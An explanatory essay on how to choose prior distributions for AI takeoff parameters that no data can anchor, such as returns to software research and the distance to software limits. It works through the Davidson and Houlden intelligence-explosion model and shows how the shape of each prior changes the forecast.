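# Choosing prior distributions for AI takeoff parameters that no data can anchor

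## What takeoff models ask for and how ignorance is put into numbers

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Nobody knows how long it would last. The case for a short takeoff rests on a feedback loop. In its classic form, described in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill), AI systems design better AI software, the improved systems do the next round of design, and progress may speed up with each round. Diminishing returns work against this, because in most fields of research the easy discoveries tend to come first and later ones take more effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from empirical evidence that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns. That still leaves open how probable this is and how fast progress would be.

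Small differences matter here because they compound. Suppose AI software takes a year to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold gain, then take about nine years. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, the same gain takes 57 years. People are bad at estimating such results by intuition, and a takeoff model has several such quantities that affect one another, so researchers write the relations as equations and use a computer to work through them.

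### Inputs with data and inputs without

Some inputs to these equations are anchored by data. Analysts can reconstruct the history of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training and running AI systems, and of algorithmic efficiency, the compute saved when newer software matches the performance of older software. Their estimates have errors, sometimes large ones, but more observations reduce them.

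An unanchored parameter is a model input whose value under the modeled conditions can't be estimated from existing data. One example is the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* for the past, when people did the research and the supply of chips for their experiments kept growing. But a takeoff model requires a value of *r* for the period after full automation of AI research, when AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Research labor could then grow much faster than the stock of chips, and the software would reach levels of efficiency that nobody has yet tried to improve on.

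The parallel-labor exponent, *p*, is hard to estimate for a similar reason. Multiplying the number of researchers working at once by *N* multiplies the pace of progress by $N^p$. For ordinary growth in staff, the choice of *p* makes a modest difference. Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 1.2 if *p* is 0.3 and by 1.6 if *p* is 0.7. With 500 times the researchers, the same two values multiply the pace by about 6 and about 77. No laboratory has ever multiplied its skilled staff by 500 all at once, so there is no data for estimating *p* at that scale.

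Another parameter is the distance to limits, or how much more efficient AI software could become before no further gain is possible. Nobody has observed those limits. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, who helped build its 2025 takeoff model, said in a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that he had asked people in interviews to guess how large the gains beyond the human brain's efficiency could be. He called the resulting estimates "especially speculative."

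Data can anchor a parameter over only part of its range. There is evidence about *r* near present levels of software, but none about *r* twenty doublings later. A curve may fit the existing points closely and have narrow error bars, but those error bars are valid only if the curve keeps its form.

### From a prior to a probability

A modeler without data still has to specify the model's parameters, usually by giving each one a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before relevant data arrive. In ordinary statistics, data then arrive and the modeler uses Bayes's theorem to update the prior, multiplying its density at each value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true. Rescaling the result gives the posterior distribution. With enough observations, people who started from quite different priors usually reach similar posteriors.

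A takeoff modeler has no data to correct the prior on an unanchored parameter, so the prior goes straight into the answer. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, reviewed the many rules proposed for choosing priors under ignorance. They found some of the rules reasonable for large samples, but concluded that when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution."

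The standard way to get from priors to a forecast is Monte Carlo simulation: running a model thousands of times with parameters drawn at random from their priors. The computer picks a value of *r*, a value of *p*, a distance to limits and so on, solves the equations for that set of values, and records how fast AI progressed. Then it picks another set. A year of progress, in this literature, is the amount of AI progress made in one year at the pace of the early 2020s. If 1,200 runs out of 10,000 squeeze ten such years into one, the modeler reports a probability of 12%. (The simplest simulations draw each parameter separately. A modeler can also correlate them, so that high values of one tend to come with high values of another.)

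More runs reduce only the sampling error. With 10,000 runs, a result of 12% has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. This measures how precisely the runs estimate what the priors imply, and even a million runs would provide no evidence about whether the priors were any good.

### Four distributions

Four distributions cover most of what a modeler is likely to reach for. The uniform distribution has the density

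$$f(x)=\frac{1}{b-a}\quad\text{for } a\le x\le b$$

and zero elsewhere. It gives equal probability to equal differences, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 9,001 and 9,002. It excludes everything outside the bounds *a* and *b*.

The normal distribution is the bell curve, with center μ and spread σ:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Under a normal distribution, the true value is as likely to lie a given distance above the center as below it. The distribution allows any value, even a negative one, which is awkward for quantities that have to be positive. Its tails also thin out very fast.

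A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios between two bounds, and none outside them:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{x\,\ln(b/a)}\quad\text{for } a\le x\le b$$

A value between 1 and 10 is now as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000.

Under a lognormal prior, the logarithm of the parameter follows a bell curve, so the density for *x* above zero is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{x\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\ln x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

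Here the true value is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it, and any positive value is possible.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of prior matters. A modeler thinks that an improvement factor lies between 1 and 10,000 and knows nothing else about it. The uniform and log-uniform priors use those numbers as hard bounds. The normal and lognormal priors have no such bounds, so the modeler fits them with 5% of the probability below 1 and 5% above 10,000.

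| Prior | Median | Chance above 1,000 | Chance above 10,000 | Chance above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5,000 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 5,000 | 91% | 5% | practically 0 |
| Log-uniform | 100 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 100 | 21% | 5% | 0.7% |

If a model produced extreme speeds whenever this factor exceeded 1,000, their probability would be 90% under the uniform prior and 25% under the log-uniform prior, though both use the same stated range. If the threshold were 100,000, the log-uniform prior would rule out extreme speeds however many times the model was run, while the lognormal prior would give them about one chance in 150. The normal prior also puts almost 5% of its probability below zero, where a factor of improvement is meaningless, so the modeler has to cut that part off.

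### The principle of indifference

The oldest proposal for correctly expressing ignorance as a distribution is to assign equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favor one over another. Laplace used this rule, and John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors.

Keynes himself warned that the rule could lead to contradictions. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells his simplest illustration, a book whose cover nobody has seen. The cover is either red or not red, so the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1. Kass and Wasserman give an example about life around the star Sirius. If the alternatives are life and no life, life gets 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets,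 it gets 1/3. Kass and Wasserman do not think this does much damage in practice, because a scientist can use judgment to pick the level of detail that suits the problem.

That reply is weaker for a continuous quantity such as *r*, where there is no list of cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard example, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 foot long. With edge length uniform, the chance of an edge below half a foot is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces between 0 and 1 square foot, and an edge below half a foot is a face below a quarter of a square foot, so with face area uniform the chance is 1/4. With volume uniform it is 1/8. In general, for edge length *L* and indifference over its *k*-th power,

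$$P(L<\tfrac12)=P(L^k<2^{-k})=2^{-k}$$

and by choosing *k* one can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Takeoff modelers face this kind of choice. Suppose a modeler knows only that AI software will take between 1 and 12 months to double. If the doubling time is uniformly distributed, the chance of doubling in under 2 months is 1/11, or 9%. But the modeler could equally well have described the range as 1 to 12 doublings a year. If that rate is uniformly distributed, the chance of more than six doublings a year, which is the same event, is 6/11, or 55%. The answers differ because each variable is the reciprocal of the other, so a distribution that is uniform in one is skewed in the other. Norton finds the same structure in the colors of light, which can be described by wavelength or by frequency.

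Forecasts of when AI will arrive have faced a similar problem of putting ignorance into numbers. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a 2021 report in which Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 while assuming very little about how AI works. Davidson treated AGI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule, the simplest for such a series, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* failures and no successes. With one trial a year, people at the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where the field of AI began, should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore used the history of other technologies to set a much lower starting chance.

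He still had to decide what counted as a trial, and his central estimate for 2036 varied almost fourfold depending on the choice. It was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. He gave each definition a third of the weight. This is a milder problem than the cubes, because edge and volume describe the same fact, whereas each definition of a trial implies a different claim about what drives progress, and somebody might find evidence for one of those claims.

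### Jeffreys's rule and its bounds

Dependence on the choice of variable was once a leading objection to Bayesian statistics. The statistician R. A. Fisher pressed this objection, and according to teaching notes from Duke University, it nearly ended the subject's development until Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, revived it in the mid-20th century. For a quantity that can take any positive value, such as the typical size σ of a measurement error, Jeffreys used a prior density proportional to 1/σ. As Kass and Wasserman explain, his chief justification was that the rule keeps the same form when the quantity is raised to a power, so statisticians get the same prior whether they work with σ or σ².

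The density $1/x$ follows from two requirements. First, a change of unit, such as from months to years, should leave relative probabilities unchanged. Only densities of the form $x^a$ satisfy this. Second, the density should keep its form when $x$ is replaced by $y=1/x$, as when a modeler replaces a doubling time with a growth rate. The change-of-variables formula turns $x^a$ into $y^{-a-2}$, so the form stays the same only if $a=-a-2$, which gives $a=-1$. The Wolfram Data Repository's *A Catalog of Jeffreys Priors* gives a shorter argument from the reciprocal alone, but that argument is incomplete because $1/(1+x^2)$ also keeps its form under the reciprocal. The change-of-unit requirement excludes it.

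A density proportional to 1/*x* is flat on a logarithmic scale, so this is the log-uniform prior without its bounds. Raising *x* to a power stretches that scale and taking its reciprocal flips it, but the density stays flat in both cases. In the doubling-time example, the log-uniform prior gives the same probability, ln 2/ln 12 or 28%, to doubling in under 2 months and to more than six doublings a year. This consistency is an advantage over the uniform prior, and probably the best argument for using the log-uniform prior.

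Without bounds, however, 1/*x* is not a probability distribution. The area under it from *a* to *b* is ln(*b*/*a*), which grows without limit as *b* goes to infinity or *a* goes to zero, so no constant can scale the total to 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Lindley (2009), who had attended Jeffreys's lectures, recalled in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* that Jeffreys was satisfied with a prior uniform over the whole number line if it gave a sensible posterior. But producing a posterior requires data. Monte Carlo simulation draws directly from the prior, which is impossible if the prior is improper.

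So the modeler has to supply bounds, and the bounds then decide the probability of extreme values. Under a log-uniform prior the chance of exceeding a threshold *t* between them is

$$P(x>t)=\frac{\ln(b/t)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

A log-uniform distribution with bounds of 1 and 10,000 gives a 25% chance of exceeding 1,000. Raising the upper bound to 100 million increases that chance to 62.5%. The lower bound also matters. If the edges of van Fraassen's cubes are log-uniform from a quarter of a foot to 1 foot, half of them are shorter than half a foot. That share rises to 85% if the lower bound is a hundredth of a foot, and to 95% if it is a millionth. Someone who does not know how far AI software can improve does not know where to put the upper bound either, so the rule does not solve the hardest part of choosing a prior for the distance to limits.

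Jeffreys's argument also probably does not fully carry over to takeoff parameters. The derivation needs a unit that can be changed, but *r* and the distance to limits are ratios and have no units. The value *r* = 1 is special because it separates slowing progress from accelerating progress, and a rule that treats all scales alike cannot account for that. Jeffreys himself later claimed less for such rules. Kass and Wasserman quote him insisting in 1931 that a proposition has one and only one probability on given data. By the 1950s he was suggesting that scientists could settle on priors by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. A log-uniform prior on a takeoff parameter seems easiest to defend as a convention of this kind, for treating ratios evenly.

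### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wanted more than a convention. Two people with the same information, he held, should assign the same prior. His method was to consider all the distributions that agree with what is known and choose the one with the greatest entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which measures how spread out a distribution is. With *n* possible outcomes and no other information, the maximum puts 1/*n* on each, so the principle of indifference comes back as a special case. The advantage lies with partial knowledge. If experiments have fixed the average of some quantity, the method finds the most spread-out distribution with that average and adds no further assumption.

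Maximum entropy still requires a choice of variable. For a factor *x* between 1 and 10,000, maximizing the entropy of *x* gives a uniform prior on *x*, while maximizing the entropy of ln *x* gives a log-uniform prior. The chance that *x* exceeds 1,000 is 90% under the uniform prior and 25% under the log-uniform one. Kass and Wasserman describe the same problem with an ordinary die. An observer who records the top face, and whether the visible side faces show fewer spots than the top face, the same number, or more, has 14 possible outcomes. Maximum entropy gives each outcome a probability of 1/14, so the six faces no longer have equal chances.

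Jaynes recognized that continuous parameters needed a further principle. He proposed finding the transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one and requiring the prior to stay the same under them. Where a change of unit is such a transformation, this gives 1/*x* again. Somebody still has to judge which transformations leave the problem equivalent. The physics of the instrument can settle that for a measurement error, but settling it for the returns to research after full automation would take knowledge of the process that the modeler does not have.

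Norton thinks the search for the right distribution is mistaken from the start. He accepts as a truism the part of Keynes's principle that says a person with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, but he denies that a probability can always represent this attitude. If two coins are on display and nothing is known about how they got there, complete ignorance gives the same support *I* to "the first shows heads and the second tails," to "the first shows tails and the second heads," and to "exactly one shows heads." The third statement is true whenever either of the first two is, so if *I* were a probability, it would have to equal *I* + *I*. It would then be zero, and the probabilities of all the outcomes could not add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics of indifference would assign a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from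 0 to 1, or no probability at all. A modeler who takes that advice has no single distribution to draw from, and can only run the model at chosen values of the parameter and report the results for each.

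## Returns to AI software research and the shape of the prior

In their takeoff model, which Forethought published in August 2025, Davidson and his coauthor Tom Houlden gave each of four uncertain inputs a prior and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The most important input is probably *r*, the returns to software research, so the forecast depends heavily on how they chose its prior.

### How the model works

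*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* covers the period after full automation of AI research. Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of chips fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. Leaving out constants that only set the units, their equation of motion for the level of software *S* is

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=a\,R^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta},\qquad R=L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

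Here *R* is the research input, which combines the labor *L* of the AI researchers with the compute *C* available for experiments. The exponent α is the weight on labor. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

The feedback loop comes in through *L*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *S*. With *C* fixed, the growth rate of software is then

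$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so each doubling of *S* multiplies the next doubling time by $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$. Davidson and Houlden define $p=\lambda\alpha$, which is the parallel-labor exponent, and $r=\lambda\alpha/\beta$. This turns the rule into

$$D_{n+1}=D_n\times 2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

When *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. The size of the change depends on both *r* and *p*.

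| Input | Prior | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | Log-uniform | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | Log-uniform | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to limits | Uniform | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |
| Parallel-labor exponent (*p*) | Log-uniform | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers suggested that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times faster, and a simple economic model gave a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. The median for *p* is 0.3, the product of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

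They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress. Achieving three years of AI progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software gains, or 24 doublings, and ten years of progress requires 80.

At least three years of progress happened within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years of progress did in 18%. For four months instead of one year, the figures were 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

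Software can make three years of progress in one year without the pace accelerating. With an eightfold speed-up, software doubles every 11 days. At that pace it would double 32 times in a year, which is four years of progress. Three years of progress takes 24 doublings, which would fit into the first year even if *r* stayed at 0.9 and each doubling took a little longer than the last. At the median speed-up, ten years of progress can't fit into one year unless *r* is above 1.

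### Why *r* = 1 is a threshold

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The first doubling therefore takes two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, two systems take three months to write the next six papers, and four systems take 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two systems write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. The total time is then 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on, which stays below eight months however many doublings there are.

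The same sum works for the Davidson and Houlden model if *r* stays constant and software has no ceiling. The doubling times form a geometric series with the ratio

$$q=2^{-p(1-1/r)}$$

For *r* above 1, *q* is below 1. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, infinitely many doublings take

$$T_0+T_0q+T_0q^2+\dots=\frac{T_0}{1-q}$$

With a doubling time of three months and an eightfold speed-up, $T_0$ is 0.375 months. Setting *p* at 0.3 gives these results:

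| *r* | Each doubling time as a share of the last | Time to unlimited progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.8% | 15 years |
| 1.1 | 98% | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 97% | 11 months |
| 2 | 90% | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 86% | 2.7 months |
| Infinite | 81% | 2.0 months |

Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail at some point before the end of the series. Davidson and Houlden look for the fastest single year in each run. With a constant *r* above 1 and no ceiling, every run would eventually contain a year with ten years of progress, or even a thousand. Their prior puts 58% of its probability on values of *r* above 1, so without a ceiling the chance of ten years of progress in one year would be at least 58%. In their simulation it is 18%, because they make *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

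Two models with the same *r* can imply different speeds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4, and ignore compute for experiments. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, whereas the Davidson and Houlden rule with *p* at 0.3 would give 94% for the same *r*. Chan and colleagues include no initial speed-up and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Continuing their series gives unlimited progress at about 19 months. They condition their result on *r* staying constant and no other bottleneck appearing.

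The equation of motion may also be wrong for such extreme conditions. The economist Charles Jones devised it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that it doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes, though real experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a model with such a limit, which adds another parameter, so knowing that *r* is above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

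### Where the first estimate of *r* comes from

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of *r* = 1.4 for computer vision, which *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) obtained by Bayesian updating. That paper gave λ and β half-Cauchy priors, which allow any positive value and have very heavy tails. Its equation has one research input and no separate term for compute, so *r* at this stage is λ/β. Together the two priors imply a prior on *r* with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, about three orders of magnitude.

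They then updated on a single data point. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field. The posterior for *r* had a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

One data point can narrow *r* this much because, when research effort and software both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer vision, that division gives 1.45, almost the same as the posterior median. The data point narrows λ and β individually much less, and the 90% interval for λ still runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

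Assuming steady growth can mislead, however, as Erdil and colleagues found with the chess program Stockfish. They had 255 data points on its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth rates gives an *r* of 2.4, but fitting the full series gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Computer vision has no such series, so nobody can check whether its estimate of 1.4 has the same error. Erdil and colleagues also warn that estimates from so little data depend on exactly how the priors are set up. For example, their choice of a typical time scale for progress mattered a good deal.

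Researchers disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to chess because the data are much better. Davidson and Houlden describe the computer vision estimate as the best-quality data on the question. Computer vision is closer to modern AI, but the estimate measures training efficiency, and the feedback loop depends more directly on how efficiently trained systems run.

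Ho and Whitfill later added language models, using the same method and measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The paper count leaves out contributions from neighboring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. If the number of researchers in the wider field grew more slowly than the paper count, the true *r* would be higher.

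### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden made five adjustments to the 1.4 to make it apply to fully automated research. The last column below shows what their prior would have implied at each stage if they had stopped there and used a log-uniform distribution from one third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards | Basis | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
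| None (computer vision) | 1.4 | Data, but only one growth rate | 65% |
| Better capabilities | 2.8 | Judgment, informed by two kinds of study | 97% |
| Improvements after initial training | 4 | Judgment | 100% |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Judgment | 100% |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measurements, applied by judgment | 74% |
| Progress getting harder by 2030 | 1.2 | A guess about the distance to limits | 58% |

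The multiplications are right: 1.4 × 2 is 2.8, 2.8 × 1.45 is about 4, and 3 × 9/16 is about 1.7. Taken together, the upward adjustments multiply *r* by 2.9 and the downward ones by 0.3, so they nearly cancel. Starting from the chess estimate and making the same adjustments would give an *r* of about 0.7 and a 34% chance of exceeding 1. Starting from the language-model estimate would give about 1.6 and 72%. (This is only a rough comparison, because the correction for hardware scale comes from image-recognition data.)

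A more efficient training method can produce a smarter system as well as a cheaper one. To account for this in *r*, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as a given gain in its ability. They estimated that *r* should be multiplied by 1.7 based on small machine-learning experiments and by 2.5 based on studies of human productivity, and they chose 2.

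That conversion may have no correct value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the conversion implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If no number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability could be worth far more than a factor of 2. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could also lower *r*.

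Davidson and Houlden checked their result by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI systems. They got an *r* of 1 to 2 and concluded that *r* was still fairly likely to exceed 1. The check leaves out the three downward adjustments in their main estimate. Including them would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so the case for an *r* above 1 depends on gains in capability much more than the check suggests.

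**Improvements after initial training.** Developers also improve AI systems by fine-tuning them, writing better prompts and giving them tools. Eth and Davidson thought these gains might raise *r* by up to a factor of 2. Davidson and Houlden used a factor of 1.45, partly because such gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

**No growth in compute for experiments.** Davidson and Houlden lower *r* from 4 to 3 because the AI researchers in their scenario get no additional chips. Their own equation suggests a larger cut. Writing *g* for a growth rate, steady growth in the past would have satisfied

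$$\frac{g_S}{g_L}=r\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{g_C}{g_L}\right)$$

A study of past researchers measures the left side. If α is 0.5 and compute grows as fast as the number of researchers, *r* is half the measured ratio, which would lower 4 to 2. The remaining adjustments would then bring *r* to about 0.8, with a 39% chance of exceeding 1.

Ho and Whitfill would cut *r* further. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labor for the other third, so they divide *r* by three, which puts all their own estimates below 1. If this cut replaced the step from 4 to 3, the Davidson and Houlden estimate would end at about 0.5, with a 21% chance of exceeding 1. Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while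 the training efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth, with compute weighted two-thirds and labor one-third, gives returns of about 0.96 before the division by three.

Davidson and Houlden make the smaller cut because, they argue, the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of the leading models. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so researchers never got to do many more experiments of that size. This may well be true, but it creates a bigger problem for the model. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labor can substitute for compute. When it allows for experiments that have to grow with the leading models, it finds almost no substitution. In that case, adding AI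 researchers without adding chips would achieve very little, whatever the value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate degree of substitution, at which more labor always helps.

Some algorithms only become useful on large computers, so researchers with ever larger computers could keep finding easy improvements at each new scale. That won't be possible when the hardware stays the same. OpenAI measured efficiency in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by 9/16 to reflect the difference.

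This is the only adjustment that uses a direct comparison of measured rates of progress. Extending it from image recognition to all AI software, including improvements made after initial training, still requires judgment. The true correction could be larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few innovations that work best at large scale.

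Davidson and Houlden lower *r* from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for progress getting harder by 2030. They assume that *r* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the limits of software. They put those limits ten orders of magnitude away and expect software to cover three of the ten by 2030.

The subtraction is right, but the distance doesn't match the rest of the model. In the simulation, the median distance to limits is 11 orders of magnitude *after* full automation. If software covers three orders of magnitude before then, the distance today is 14, which a variant of the simulation that starts before full automation also uses. Reducing 1.7 by 3/14 gives an *r* of 1.34 instead of 1.2, and a 63% chance that *r* exceeds 1.

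### Same range, different shapes

Davidson and Houlden put bounds of 0.4 and 3.6 around their median of 1.2, a factor of three in each direction. They do not derive that factor from data. Keeping the same two numbers and changing only the shape of the prior has a large effect:

| Prior | Use of 0.4 and 3.6 | Median *r* | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in 1/*r* | Hard bounds | 0.72 | 33% |
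| Log-uniform | Hard bounds | 1.2 | 58% |
| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.2 | 61% |
| Uniform in *r* | Hard bounds | 2.0 | 81% |
| Normal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 2.0 | 85% |

The three results with hard bounds take one line each:

$$\frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 9}=0.58,\qquad \frac{3.6-1}{3.6-0.4}=0.81,\qquad \frac{1-1/3.6}{1/0.4-1/3.6}=0.33$$

The normal prior is the easiest to reject because it puts 2% of its probability on negative values of *r*, which would mean that more research makes software worse.

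A uniform prior on 1/*r* is less contrived than it may look, because 1/*r* is the number of times cumulative research effort has to double for software to double once. Economists who study how quickly ideas get harder to find often work with β, which equals 1/*r* when λα is 1. Someone used to thinking in those terms could naturally spread probability evenly over 1/*r*, which would make an explosion look unlikely. The log-uniform prior gives an explosion a 58% probability whether it is placed on *r* or 1/*r*, which is a reason to prefer it if the modeler knows only the range.

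Besides the range, Davidson and Houlden had a median of 1.2, which they worked out first. The uniform priors in the table have different medians. A uniform prior on *r* from 0 to 2.4 would have a median of 1.2, and it would give a 58% chance that *r* exceeds 1, the same as the log-uniform prior. So most of the spread in the table comes from the different medians that the shapes imply.

For a log-uniform prior with median *m* and bounds a factor of *k* above and below it, the chance is

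$$P(r>1)=\frac12+\frac{\ln m}{2\ln k}$$

as long as 1 lies between the bounds. With *m* at 1.2, bounds a factor of two away give 63%, and bounds a factor of ten away give 54%. As the bounds widen further the chance approaches 50%, whatever the median. A modeler who expresses complete ignorance in this way ends up at even odds simply because the prior is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The half-Cauchy priors of Erdil and colleagues also implied exactly 50% before they looked at any data.

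The lognormal is probably the best choice of these five. Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by multiplying an uncertain estimate by five uncertain adjustments. Errors in the adjustments multiply, so their logarithms add, and a sum of many independent errors tends toward a normal distribution. If each adjustment were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the combined error would typically be a factor of $1.5^{\sqrt5}$, or about 2.5. The 90% interval for *r* would then run from about 0.27 to 5.3. That is wider than their bounds, but the chance that *r* exceeds 1 would still be 58%. The errors may not be independent, since two of the adjustments concern the effects of fixed hardware.

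Cutting the prior off at *r* = 3.6 does little harm. A lognormal prior puts 5% of its probability above that value, but raising *r* from 3.6 to infinity only shortens the time to unlimited progress from 2.7 months to 2.0.

None of the five shapes represents the possibility that labor can't substitute for compute at all. That would stop the feedback loop rather than shift *r* slightly, so it needs its own probability, separate from the distribution over *r*. A modeler who gave it a 30% chance and kept the log-uniform prior for the other 70% would lower the probability of accelerating progress from 58% to 41%.

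## Distance to the limits of AI software and the width of the range

The returns to research determine whether software progress speeds up, and the distance to limits determines how long it can continue. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives this distance a uniform prior from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software) grew about tenfold a year in the early 2020s, so Davidson and Houlden count one order of magnitude as one year of progress. A run that draws a distance of 6 orders of magnitude can contain at most six years of progress, even if *r* is very high.

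Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the limits of AI software in two steps. They asked how much less efficiently the first fully automated AI researchers would learn than people do, and then how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning.

### The gap to human learning

The human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so a lifetime of learning (30 years, or about 10^9 seconds) takes about 10^24 calculations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers will use 10^28 calculations to train the first AI that fully automates AI research, and that each calculation the trained AI performs will be as useful for research as one in an expert's brain. Its training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. Both numbers are uncertain, so they use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

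The gap depends directly on the size of the training run, which is a guess. If training takes ten times as much compute to reach the same ability, the gap is one order of magnitude wider. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes a run of 10^29 calculations, which makes the gap 5 orders of magnitude, and gives no range for that figure. Adding the same estimate for gains beyond human learning, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, gives a total of 9 to 15.

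This difference matters for the forecast, because ten years of progress can't happen in one year unless software has at least ten years of progress left. A uniform prior from 6 to 16 gives that a 60% chance, and one from 9 to 15 gives it 83%.

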